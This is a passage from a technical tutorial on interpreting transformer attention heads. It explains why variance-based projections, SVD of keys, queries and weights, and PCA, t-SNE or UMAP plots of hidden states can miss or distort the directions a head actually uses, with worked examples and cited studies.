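If the training data contain only contexts like the one in the top row, where the keys differ in their first coordinate, the rank-1 head looks perfect. The data may well include all four keys, but never (5, 1) and (5, −1) in the same context. More prompts of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but a single context with both keys would. The explained variance does not reveal it either, because the projection moves each key by exactly 1 in both contexts.

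The reason is that attention depends on differences between scores, and

$$q \cdot k_1 - q \cdot k_2 = q \cdot (k_1 - k_2).$$

Which of two keys a head attends to more depends only on how the keys differ. A strong direction determines most comparisons, but when two keys have the same value along it, the difference in attention depends only on the weak directions. In the bracket model, the distinction between odd and even depths may have been such a strong direction.

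A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the first coordinate were ±50, the first direction would hold 99.96% of the variance, but the full head would still split its attention 88% to 12% between (50, 1) and (50, −1), while the rank-1 head would split it evenly.

### The ranking depends on an arbitrary scale

Now multiply the second coordinate of every query by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every key by 10. The queries become (±5, ±10) and the keys (±5, ±0.1). Every score stays the same, since 10 × 0.1 is still 1. But the second direction now holds about two thirds of the joint variance:

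$$\frac{100 + 0.01}{(25 + 25) + (100 + 0.01)} \approx 0.67.$$

An SVD of the stacked keys and queries would therefore rank that direction first. The rank-1 head would get the bottom row of the table right and the top row wrong. The SVD would thus pick different directions as most important for two heads that behave identically on every possible input.

Any invertible matrix $A$ gives a change of this kind:

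$$q \to A^\top q, \qquad k \to A^{-1} k, \qquad (A^\top q) \cdot (A^{-1} k) = q^\top A A^{-1} k = q \cdot k.$$

In the example, $A$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for the query and key weights, so a model could have either version built in. For a head with 128 dimensions, $A$ has 16,384 entries to choose. A rotation turns the axes without changing the components' ranking, but other choices of $A$ can reorder them.

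Multiplying all the keys by one constant changes the balance between keys and queries but leaves the ranking of directions within the keys unchanged. Stretching the keys along a single direction can change that ranking, even in an SVD of the keys alone. If the keys were (±5, ±10) and the queries (±5, ±0.1), the second direction would hold 80% of the keys' variance.

Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which favours choices of $A$ that make queries and keys about equally strong, so a hundredfold imbalance is probably rare. But this balance comes from the penalty, so it isn't evidence that the strongest directions are the ones the head needs most.

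Rotary encoding removes most of this freedom. It puts a rotation $R_{j-i}$ between the query and the key, so the score after the change is $q^\top A R_{j-i} A^{-1} k$. This equals the original score for all vectors only if $A R_{j-i} = R_{j-i} A$ at every distance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) works out which matrices satisfy this condition. $A$ can turn each pair of coordinates that rotate together by any angle and scale it by any factor. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 128 for a 128-dimensional head. $A$ has more freedom if several pairs rotate at the same speed. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) also finds that only a much smaller group of changes leaves the scores unchanged under rotary encoding, and presents this group as a complete account of the symmetry.

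If the invented head used rotary position embeddings, its two coordinates would form a single pair, and stretching only one of them would change the scores. A real head might have 64 pairs, each with its own arbitrary scale, so the ranking of directions in different pairs still depends partly on those scales.

### When the sample lacks the feature

A projection can miss an important direction because the sample doesn't vary along it. If every key in the sample had 1 as its second coordinate, the centred data would have no variance in that direction, and SVD could not find it, however many components a researcher kept.

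Friedman and colleagues compare this to research on the retina. Early experiments used simple bars and grids as stimuli. More recordings with these stimuli could not have shown what some retinal neurons do, because those neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background.

A feature can also be in the sample but account for very little of its variance, even when the model has learned the feature perfectly.

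### Features that a network computes but represents weakly

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report several features of an input, each through its own output. In the basic experiment, the input was 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether four others contained an odd number of ones. After training, the network reported both features correctly for all the held-out inputs.

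In *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), the network's last step was the same kind of yes-or-no decision for both features. In the layer just before it, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. With only the top two principal components of that layer, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

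They also checked that the network used the hard feature. They estimated how the layer differed between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. A large enough push along the hard feature's direction flipped the answer about that feature on every test input, without changing any answer about the easy one. Flipping the answer took a smaller push for the hard feature than for the easy one, even though the hard feature's direction had less variance.

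The order of learning explains some of the imbalance. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Another cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature through different intermediate steps, which spreads the variance over more directions. The gap vanished when Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned them all perfectly.

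Networks sometimes represent easier features more weakly than harder ones, so researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming that weak features are difficult or rare. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. In transformers that classified bracket sequences, maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. Near the output, a much simpler feature, the type of the first bracket, explained more.

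The same problem affects individual coordinates. In the follow-up, most units in the layer responded to the easy feature, and even units that encoded the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. By a standard measure, a network that computed both features was very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Two attention heads could likewise have similar plots even though one computes a feature that the other doesn't.

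These experiments measured hidden states in small networks, so they are only indirect evidence about attention heads. The analogy is closest for keys, because a query with a large coordinate can amplify a small difference between keys, much as an output layer can amplify a small difference in a hidden state. Friedman and colleagues suggest that weak representation might explain why their projected models failed on harder inputs, and Lampinen and colleagues think their own results hint at this too. Neither group has shown that the bracket or code models failed for this reason.

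### Softmax and small errors

Softmax can turn a slight error in the scores into a large change in attention. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the attention weights of two keys with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, then without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$

$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} = e^{s_1 - s_2}.$$

An error of 0.1 in the difference changes this ratio by about 11%, an error of 1 by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 3 by a factor of 20. In the invented head, each rank-1 score is only about 4% off, but the errors go in opposite directions and cancel the difference between the scores.

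Softmax can also make a large error harmless. In the top row of the table, the key (−5, 1) has a score of −24, and an error of 20 in that score would not visibly change the attention weights. The average error over all scores is therefore a poor guide to attention, because it includes errors on keys that would get almost no attention anyway.

The effect of an error in the scores also depends on the values. Lesens and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in an attention layer's output, in which the error in the scores is multiplied by the size of the values. If two tokens have the same value, how the head divides its attention between them doesn't affect its output.

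To find out why a projection failed, a researcher can compare how much of each vector it discards on familiar and new inputs. If it discards much more on the new inputs, the sample probably lacked a feature. If it discards about the same amount but attention changes far more on the new inputs, as in the invented head, the sample contained the necessary information, but in a direction with little variance.

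### Small singular values in trained weights

Another way to test whether weak directions matter is to remove the small singular values of the weight matrices themselves. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, did this in Pythia, a language model with 410 million parameters. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size and split them into ten equal groups. Then they set one group to zero in all the matrices of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

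Removing the largest singular values did a lot of damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, smaller singular values also contributed, but less as they got smaller. This is decent evidence that stronger directions in these matrices matter more on average. In the feed-forward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing some of the groups in the middle.

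Staats and colleagues also compared the weights with the hidden states that enter each layer. In Llama-8B, some of the weakest directions of the key matrices lined up closely with principal directions of those hidden states. This overlap suggests that training adjusted the weak directions to the data rather than leaving them random, but it doesn't show that the model needs them.

Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from nearly all the matrices after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, but removing them first and then fine-tuning made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that small singular values become important during fine-tuning. They warn that removing these values from an aligned model might undo its alignment, though they did not test this.

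The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model that loses these directions before fine-tuning can relearn whatever they did. The experiments also don't test directions within one head, since a layer's query matrix serves all of its heads. And a direction that matters only in rare contexts could have little effect on average performance on ordinary text. For keys and queries, the results are compatible with a ranking that works on average but occasionally fails, as it does in the invented head.

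### Fitting on broader data

If the sample lacks a feature, Friedman and colleagues suggest adding inputs that contain it. But it is hard to know which inputs to add, and someone who already knows which unfamiliar inputs will matter has less need of an explanation to predict behaviour on them.

Broader data can also leave the ranking nearly unchanged. In the invented head, adding contexts that contain both (5, 1) and (5, −1) doesn't change the components, because those keys were already in the sample. If the feature were rare, with −1 as the second coordinate of only one key in a hundred and 1 for the rest, the second direction would hold even less of the keys' variance, about 0.16%.

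Repeating the rare examples in the sample would raise this share, but the researcher would then be choosing the ranking by hand. And if rarity during training led the model to represent a feature with only a small difference between vectors, repeating examples of that feature wouldn't make the difference any larger.

Centring the keys separately within each context can help bring out weak directions. The keys (5, 1) and (5, −1) then become (0, 1) and (0, −1), leaving only the second direction. But if a researcher pools many contexts, and the keys within most of them differ in the first direction, that direction will usually dominate again.

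### Keeping more components

Keeping more components is the simplest way to recover a weak feature that is present in the sample, and keeping all of them reproduces the head exactly. The main drawback is that the result becomes harder to read. Two components fit in a plot, but the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network needed at least four, and in the code models even 16 were too few for the copying head. Adding more easy features to the network pushed the hard one further down the ranking. In plots of hidden states, a few very large coordinates can push weak features down in much the same way.

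A better guide than the percentage of variance is the length of what the projection discards. If $q_\perp$ and $k_\perp$ are the discarded parts of a query and a key, and $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{k}$ are the parts it keeps, the error in the score is

$$q \cdot k - \hat{q} \cdot \hat{k} = q_\perp \cdot k_\perp, \qquad |q_\perp \cdot k_\perp| \le \lVert q_\perp \rVert \, \lVert k_\perp \rVert.$$

In the invented head both discarded parts have length 1, so each score can be wrong by at most 1, and the difference between two scores by at most 2. An error of 2 can change the ratio of the two attention weights by a factor of 7.4. To keep every such ratio within about 10%, the product of the two discarded lengths would have to stay below roughly 0.05. These bounds are the same whether the first coordinate is 5 or 50, although the percentage of variance changes.

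The limit assumes that the discarded parts point in the most damaging direction, so meeting it will often take more components than the head needs. It also applies only to inputs whose discarded parts are at most as long as those already measured.

### Ranking directions by their effect

Instead of looking for directions in which the vectors vary, a researcher can look for the ones that best preserve the scores. Lesens and colleagues do this by applying SVD to the matrix of all dot products between keys and queries, $KQ^\top$. This matrix can be enormous, but its rank is no higher than the head's dimension, so they can get the answer from separate decompositions of $K$ and $Q$ and one small matrix. *AttSVD* pursues the same goal by weighting the keys before an ordinary SVD. With $C_Q = Q^\top Q$, the method finds the best rank-$k$ approximation of

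$$K C_Q^{1/2}.$$

The weighting stretches directions in which queries are large and shrinks directions in which they are small.

This removes the arbitrariness of the scale, which arises because changing $q$ to $A^\top q$ and $k$ to $A^{-1}k$ leaves every dot product the same. However, the method of Lesens and colleagues maps keys and queries into the reduced space differently, which makes the result harder to interpret. The reduced keys spread equally in every direction, and all the differences in strength are in the queries. A plot of the keys alone would therefore not show which direction matters most.

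The method ranks the weak direction in the invented head even lower. Over all pairs of queries and keys, the first direction adds or subtracts 25 from a score and the second adds or subtracts 1, so the first accounts for 625/626 of the squared scores, or 99.8%. By default, *AttSVD* keeps the fewest directions that retain 99% of this total, so here it would keep only the first. The squared error includes all the comparisons that the first direction settles easily, and the close ones hardly affect the total.

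Working from the weights has a similar limitation. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is also the same for every choice of $A$. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy head to respond to 20 pairs of features and chose how much each pair should add to the score. The singular values of the product reflected those amounts. This is encouraging for finding the features, but a pair that adds little to the score can still determine which of two otherwise equal keys scores higher.

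Measuring a direction's effect on attention or on the model's prediction is a more direct way to find out whether it decides what the head does. A researcher can remove one direction at a time, run the model, and rank the directions by how much the attention or prediction changes. For a 128-dimensional head, this takes 128 extra runs over the test prompts, and more to test combinations. It can also underrate two directions that encode the same distinction, since the head might need only one of them.

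The ranking of directions still depends on which contexts are tested. In the top row of the table, removing the first direction stops the head from working, while removing the second changes nothing. The bottom row shows the reverse. If only one context in a hundred is like the bottom row, the second direction will seem almost irrelevant on average, so it is worth also reporting the largest effect on any context.

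A researcher can also search for such contexts by looking through the stored keys for pairs that lie close together after the projection but get clearly different scores from one of the head's queries. Prompts that contain both tokens from such a pair are a good place to test the simplified model. In the invented head, the search would find (5, 1) and (5, −1) without anyone having to guess what the second direction encodes.

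This search is harder in a real model. A sample of 262,144 keys contains about 34 billion pairs, so the search would have to start with close neighbours in the reduced space or with a smaller sample. Keys also depend on the surrounding text, so two keys from different prompts may never occur together. If the stored keys and queries never vary along some direction, the search can't find the pairs that would depend on it.

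## What a two- or three-dimensional plot of hidden states distorts

Two keys can lie close together in a plot of their projections even if the head treats them very differently. The problem is worse for hidden states, where a plot reduces hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two or three. A plot can also suggest structure that has little to do with the model, such as a smooth curve that PCA would produce from random data.

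### Points that only seem to overlap

A PCA plot shows the part of each vector that lies within the top two or three components. If $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the plotted parts of two vectors, and $x_\perp$ and $y_\perp$ the discarded parts, then

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{x} - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_\perp - y_\perp \rVert^2.$$

Points are at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot, and points that coincide in the plot could be any distance apart. The plot keeps the same share of the average squared distance between all pairs of points as it does of the variance. If two components explain 30% of the variance, the plot loses 70% of the average squared distance.

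The label keys in Chinchilla form four clusters, roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. A perfectly regular tetrahedron has the same variance in all three dimensions, so small irregularities in the sample would determine which two dimensions appear in a flat plot. If the missing dimension ran along the edge from B to C, the plot would put those two clusters on top of each other while keeping two thirds of the variance. A reader might wrongly conclude that the head can't tell B from C.

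We can check for this by looking at each point's neighbours in the full space. One simple check counts how many of a point's ten nearest neighbours in the plot are also among its ten nearest in the full space. *k\* Distribution* (Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas, 2023) proposes a version for labelled data, which ranks all the other points by their distance from each point and records the rank of the first one with a different label. With 1,000 tightly clustered keys per letter, the nearest key to a "B" key that has a different label would have rank 1,000. If the "B" and "C" keys were thoroughly mixed, that rank would be 1 for about half of them.

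Kotyan and colleagues' method also shows when a class is split into several clumps, because the ranks are then mostly low. They tested it on image classifiers, but it should work on any labelled vectors. It discards absolute distances but still depends on a distance measure, which a few large coordinates can dominate.

### Plots with different axes

Another way to misread distances is to treat the distance between two tokens as a sign of how closely the model relates their meanings. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020) did this with *VisBERT*, an early tool for plotting hidden states. They plotted every token of a question and its accompanying passage after each layer of BERT models trained to answer questions.

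They used these plots to describe four phases. Tokens first cluster by topic, then names cluster with their attributes, then the question clusters with the facts needed to answer it, and finally the answer separates from everything else. The last phase is credible without a plot, because the model's final layer has to pick out the first and last tokens of the answer. The third phase is more interesting and harder to confirm by eye.

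van Aken and colleagues fit PCA again for every example and every layer, so the axes of one plot have no fixed relation to those of the next. Suppose two components have nearly equal variance in layer 8 and swap places in layer 9. A token could then appear to jump across the plot although its hidden state had hardly changed. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so a whole plot can flip over.

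One solution is to fit the components once, on all the layers together, so that every plot uses the same axes. Another is to measure distances in the full space, comparing the question's average distance from the supporting facts with its average distance from the rest of the passage. If the third phase is real, the supporting facts should move closer to the question relative to the other sentences. Neither method would show that the model needs this arrangement to find the answer, and van Aken and colleagues report no interventions that could test this.

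### A few coordinates that dominate the picture

Hidden states often contain a few enormous values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest value in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. In that model, such values occur in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until near the end of the network.

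By a rough calculation, an ordinary hidden state of 4,096 coordinates with a median of 0.2 has a squared length of perhaps 400. The two massive values alone give the first token a squared length of nearly 9 million. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, the first token would supply over 90% of the total squared length. A PCA plot would show the first tokens in one place and squeeze all the others into a dot.

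A plot can omit these values without losing much information about the text, but the model needs them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing the values with their average over many passages left accuracy at 68.94%. The model needs the values to be large, but their small variations from one passage to another hardly affect its accuracy.

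Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward layer, at a fixed position for each model, determines whether a token develops these values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some values in Gemma 3 exceed the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold and become infinite. Anyone recording hidden states from such a model should use a format with a wider range, since a single infinite value makes an SVD impossible.

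Some coordinates dominate instead because they are large or variable across many tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call them *rogue dimensions* in *All Bark and No Bite*. They computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens, then removed the coordinates that contributed most and recomputed it. The table shows how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explain in the last layer of each transformer. Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, is included for comparison.

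| Model | One coordinate removed | Three coordinates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |
| Word2Vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In XLNet, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changed which tokens looked similar. Yet when Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero in the last layer, the models' predictions hardly changed. The mismatch between the effects on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. In the invented head of the previous section, a direction with little variance determined where the head attended. Ranking directions by variance can therefore either understate or overstate their effect on the model.

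The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position, so if a plot splits into two clusters, colouring the points by position and by punctuation may explain the split. Listing the coordinates that contribute most to each component also helps, because a component that consists almost entirely of one coordinate is suspect.

### Removing, rescaling and standardising

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted hidden states from GPT-2 and LLaMA. They often left out the first position because its vectors were very long. In other plots they rescaled every hidden state to length 1, partly because vectors from later layers are longer and would otherwise dominate the plot.

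Rescaling keeps the directions but discards the lengths, which a researcher may also want to explain. In the bracket model, the length of a key appeared to encode its position, which a plot of unit vectors would have hidden.

*Standardising* subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has the same variance. Suppose one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate accounts for 93% of the variance and becomes the horizontal axis of the plot. After standardising, it accounts for 0.13%, and the top components come from any groups of coordinates that vary together.

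Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on similarity scores rather than plots, but PCA relies on the same coordinates and squared distances. Standardising brought the models' cosine similarities closer to human ratings of word pairs in almost every layer. The last layers had looked poor at representing word meaning, but after standardising they did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting only the mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much. Removing the top seven principal components also generally worked, although the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still did badly.

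The main risk of standardising is that it enlarges coordinates that barely vary, including any that contain only noise. Standardising the keys also changes the attention scores unless the queries are rescaled the opposite way. If a plot changes completely after standardising, neither version is necessarily wrong, but a claim based on only one of them needs other support.

### Arcs and waves from gradual change

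PCA tends to produce smooth curves from any sequence of vectors that changes gradually. The clearest case is a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps. Random steps in such a space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the walk hardly ever doubles back. After $n$ steps, the walk's coordinate along component $k$ follows a cosine wave,

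$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and its variance is proportional to $1/k^2$. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of the variance on component $k$ is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

This gives 60.8% for the first component and 15.2% for the second. A two-dimensional plot of a pure random walk therefore captures 76% of the variance, which would pass the 70% threshold that Jolliffe and Cadima mention. The plot also looks neat, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ means that the second component plotted against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly the predicted curves.

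They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, which often show such arcs. When they trained a ResNet-50 image classifier, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a constant drift. In such a walk, the first component mostly follows the drift and the others behave as they would without it.

PCA also returns wave-shaped components for smooth signals that aren't random walks. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on these "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience. Shinn showed that they appear when the signals are smooth in time or space, or when they are copies of one signal shifted in time, even if nothing in the brain oscillates. Dyer and Kording add that very different datasets can have the same principal components, such as a single cloud of points, several overlapping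 clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

Hidden states can form a gradual sequence too. Ning and colleagues averaged them over many passages and the middle layers to get one vector for each position in the text. In GPT-2, these vectors traced waves in plots of all 15 pairs of the top six components. In LLaMA, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud, but only in plots of the first few components.

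The waves alone are weak evidence that GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix, because a random walk would also give clean curves in all 15 plots. Ning and colleagues nevertheless take them as confirmation of the helix described in earlier studies. Distances in the full space are more informative. On a helix, positions one turn apart are relatively close to each other, whereas in a random walk the average squared distance between two positions keeps growing with the number of steps between them.

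Ning and colleagues are more cautious about LLaMA. They say the plots can't distinguish an effect of rotary position encoding from a gradual convergence of the heads' outputs as the number of earlier tokens grows. The output of a head that averages over 1,000 tokens changes little when one more is added, so later positions would bunch together even without rotary encoding.

A control can show how much of an arc comes from gradual change alone. Shuffling the hidden states themselves won't work, because PCA ignores the order of the rows and returns the same components. The control has to shuffle the *steps* between them:

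```
# H has one averaged hidden state per position: (n, d)
steps = H[1:] - H[:-1]
control = H[0] + cumulative_sum(shuffle_rows(steps))

compare(pca(H), pca(control))    # repeat with many shuffles
```

The shuffled path has the same endpoints and steps as the original, but loses any loop or turning point that depended on the order of the steps. If the two plots look alike, the arc shows little beyond gradual change. The comparison works best when neighbouring states are close together. If each state also contains a lot of independent noise, the steps consist mostly of that noise, and reordering them produces a path that wanders much further than the original. A simulated walk with the same number of steps and dimensions is a useful second comparison, especially for a head with 128 dimensions and thousands of positions, where the formula above doesn't strictly apply.

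An arc that matches the control may still pass through real stages. It just can't be the evidence for them.

### Keys and queries in one plot

Plots of keys and queries raise a further problem, because attention depends on dot products and a plot shows distances. AttentionViz, the tool by Yeh and colleagues, uses PCA, t-SNE or UMAP to put both sets of vectors in one picture. Dot products and distances are related by

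$$q \cdot k = \tfrac12\left(\lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2 - \lVert q - k \rVert^2\right).$$

If all the keys have the same length, the key nearest to a query always has the highest score. Otherwise, a more distant key can score higher. For the query (1, 0), the key (1, 0) is at distance 0 and scores 1, while the key (3, 2) is at distance 2.8 and scores 3. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the distant key gets 88% of the attention.

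Cosine distance has a similar weakness because it ignores length. Two keys that point in the same direction as the query both have a cosine distance of 0, even if one is three times as long and so has three times the dot-product score.

Yeh and colleagues reduce these errors by shifting the keys towards the queries and rescaling both sets to balance their lengths, neither of which changes attention. Without the rescaling, the queries can end up as a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys. Rescaling alone would not change cosine distances, but it does change them after the shift.

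Nearness is then a decent guide to attention on average, but the correlations that support this appear to be based on distances between the full vectors. Reducing the vectors to two dimensions would add errors. The plots also combine queries and keys from about 200 sentences, so a query may lie right next to a key it can't attend to, either because the key is from another sentence or, in GPT-2, because it comes later in the same sentence.

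The remedy is to display the attention itself. AttentionViz can draw lines from a token to the two tokens it attends to most. If many of these lines end at keys farther away than others in the same sentence, closeness in the plot is a poor guide to what that head attends to.

### Clusters from t-SNE and UMAP

PCA can only show a flat slice of the data. Two popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, bend and stretch the space in order to keep near neighbours together:

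- **t-SNE** turns the distances from each point into probabilities of being its neighbour, then arranges the points on the page to match those probabilities as well as possible. A setting called *perplexity* determines roughly how many neighbours each point has.
- **UMAP** connects each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph and arranges the graph on the page. Its main settings are the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between plotted points.

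Both methods can separate clusters that would overlap under PCA, but the shapes and sizes of the clusters mean little. t-SNE adapts to the local density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look about the same size. The gaps between distant clusters are also unreliable. With a small number of neighbours, either method can split a single even cloud into several clumps, because it treats chance differences in density as structure. A larger number may merge separate groups. Kotyan and colleagues criticise both methods for distorting even the local neighbourhoods they are supposed to preserve.

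Ning and colleagues used UMAP to plot the outputs of attention layers and feed-forward layers in language models, fitting it on 100,000 vectors and then plotting 500,000 others. The GPT-2 plots were very stable from run to run, but in some of the LLaMA plots, a few distant points squeezed everything else into a small area. Fitting on 500,000 vectors made this happen nearly every time, and a full day of adjusting the settings didn't eliminate it.

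Of these outliers examined in one plot, one came from a full stop after the words "Russian Pancakes", and most of the others came from a vertical bar in a different passage. UMAP placed them at almost the same spot, but in the full space the full stop and one of the bars had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, which means they were nearly perpendicular.

Their main finding was much more consistent across plots. The outputs of attention layers and feed-forward layers occupied separate regions in every UMAP run and in PCA plots, with or without rescaling the vectors to length 1. These methods distort the data in different ways, so the separation is probably real. The plots don't show whether it matters for how the model works.

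Patterns in a t-SNE or UMAP plot should therefore at least agree across runs, settings and methods. Before claiming that two clusters are close or far apart, a researcher should also measure the distance between them in the original space. Another disadvantage of these methods for explaining attention heads is that they don't return directions in the head's space, so researchers have no projection to insert into the model and no simplified model to compare with the original.

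### What plots are good for

Plots are still useful as a quick way to get ideas. Yeh and colleagues took about three hours on one graphics processor to prepare a set of texts for all 144 heads of BERT or GPT-2, and could then scan the whole model at once.

In one layer of BERT, several t-SNE plots looked like spirals. Colouring the points in one plot by token position showed that later tokens lay closer to the centre, and the attention in individual sentences confirmed that the plotted head mostly attended to the next token. The spiral might have been an artefact of t-SNE or of BERT's position vectors, but it led to a correct description of the head.

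They used the same method to find heads in an image model. In PCA plots of synthetic colour gradients, one head appeared to arrange image patches by brightness and another by hue. The heads' attention maps were consistent with this, since patches attended most to others of the same brightness or colour. The gradients ran in every direction, so the heads were probably not just matching positions.

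One expert who tried the tool liked the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Yeh and colleagues took this as a reason to connect plots with interventions. Some plotted shapes have at least partly passed tests by intervention, including Chinchilla's tetrahedron on ordinary multiple-choice prompts.

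## Decomposing the query-key product and testing a subspace by intervention

An SVD of collected keys and queries depends on the sample of inputs and on an arbitrary scale. A researcher can avoid both dependencies by decomposing the head's weights, which determine how two hidden states produce a score. Another method still uses collected data but arranges it so that everything except one feature cancels out. Both methods only find candidate directions, and an intervention is needed to show that the head uses them.

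### Paired directions from the weights

The score of token $i$ for token $j$ depends on their hidden states through a single matrix, the *query-key product*:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

In GPT-2 Small this matrix has 768 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64, the number of dimensions in a head. SVD therefore writes it as a sum of at most 64 terms, which splits the score in the same way:

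$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_m \sigma_m u_m v_m^\top, \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(x_i \cdot u_m)(x_j \cdot v_m).$$

Each term multiplies the attending token's component along $u_m$ by the earlier token's component along $v_m$. For example, $u_m$ might represent "is a pronoun" and $v_m$ "is a man's name". An SVD of stacked keys and queries can't express this pairing directly, because it uses the same directions for both tokens.

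Two negative measurements raise the score as much as two positive ones. A single pair of singular vectors can therefore match two unrelated kinds of token, one at the positive end and one at the negative end, so each end needs its own description.

Finding the pairs of singular vectors takes no data, and rescaling the keys and queries in opposite ways leaves the query-key product unchanged. But the decomposition still ranks the fine distinction (the ±1 coordinate) last in the invented head whose keys and queries are (±5, ±1). The matrix of scores between its four queries and four keys has singular values of 100 and 4, which such rescaling doesn't change. If the head computes these vectors from two features that are each ±1 in the hidden state, the query-key product has singular values of 25 and 1.

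Another problem with working from the weights alone is that the singular values don't reflect how large a feature is in the hidden states. Suppose the model stored the second feature as ±10, and both weight matrices multiplied it by 0.1 instead of 1. Every score would stay the same, but the singular value for that feature would fall from 1 to 0.01.

### Signals between heads in GPT-2

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), an early success of this approach, studied how one head influences another in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave the keys to". Earlier work had found *inhibition heads*, which reduce a later *mover head*'s attention to the repeated name, so that the mover head copies the other name.

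Merullo and colleagues applied SVD to the product of each inhibition head's value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes. They then measured how strongly the mover head's query-key product responds to each component. With $W_1$ for the component and $W_2$ for the query-key product, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert \, \lVert W_2 \rVert}.$$

This measure was too noisy to pick out the pairs already known to interact when applied to whole heads, but it was much clearer when applied to components. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average. Removing an inhibition head's highest-scoring component generally reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%, although it had little effect in one of the four heads.

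A single component can write only along one line, so the researchers replaced a head's output with different points on that line. Moving the output towards one end reduced attention to the first name, and moving it towards the other end reduced attention to the second, regardless of which name was correct. The component therefore seems to encode a position in the sentence rather than a particular name.

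They used three such components to steer the mover head between items in a longer list. When they set the components according to the position of the right answer, accuracy on three-item lists rose from 64% to 86%. With about nine or ten items, the regions for different items began to break up, which may help explain why the model does poorly on long lists.

Most of this evidence concerns what heads write. The researchers used the mover head's query-key product only as a detector and didn't split it into pairs. They found no equally clear signal in the case they examined of an earlier head affecting a later head's keys. They also didn't apply the measure to query-key products in models with rotary encoding, where a rotation comes between the query and key weight matrices.

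### When singular vectors match features

SVD always returns perpendicular directions, but a model has no obvious reason to store its features along perpendicular directions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco and colleagues asked when singular vectors should align with features. They trained a toy network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that had to respond when the attending token contained one feature and the earlier token contained another. After training, the query-key product had one large singular value, and the corresponding pair of singular vectors lay along those two features.

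They also proved what the directions should be. If $x_1$ is the feature in the attending token, $y_1$ the feature in the earlier one, and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the sums of $xx^\top$ and $yy^\top$ over all the features on each side, then

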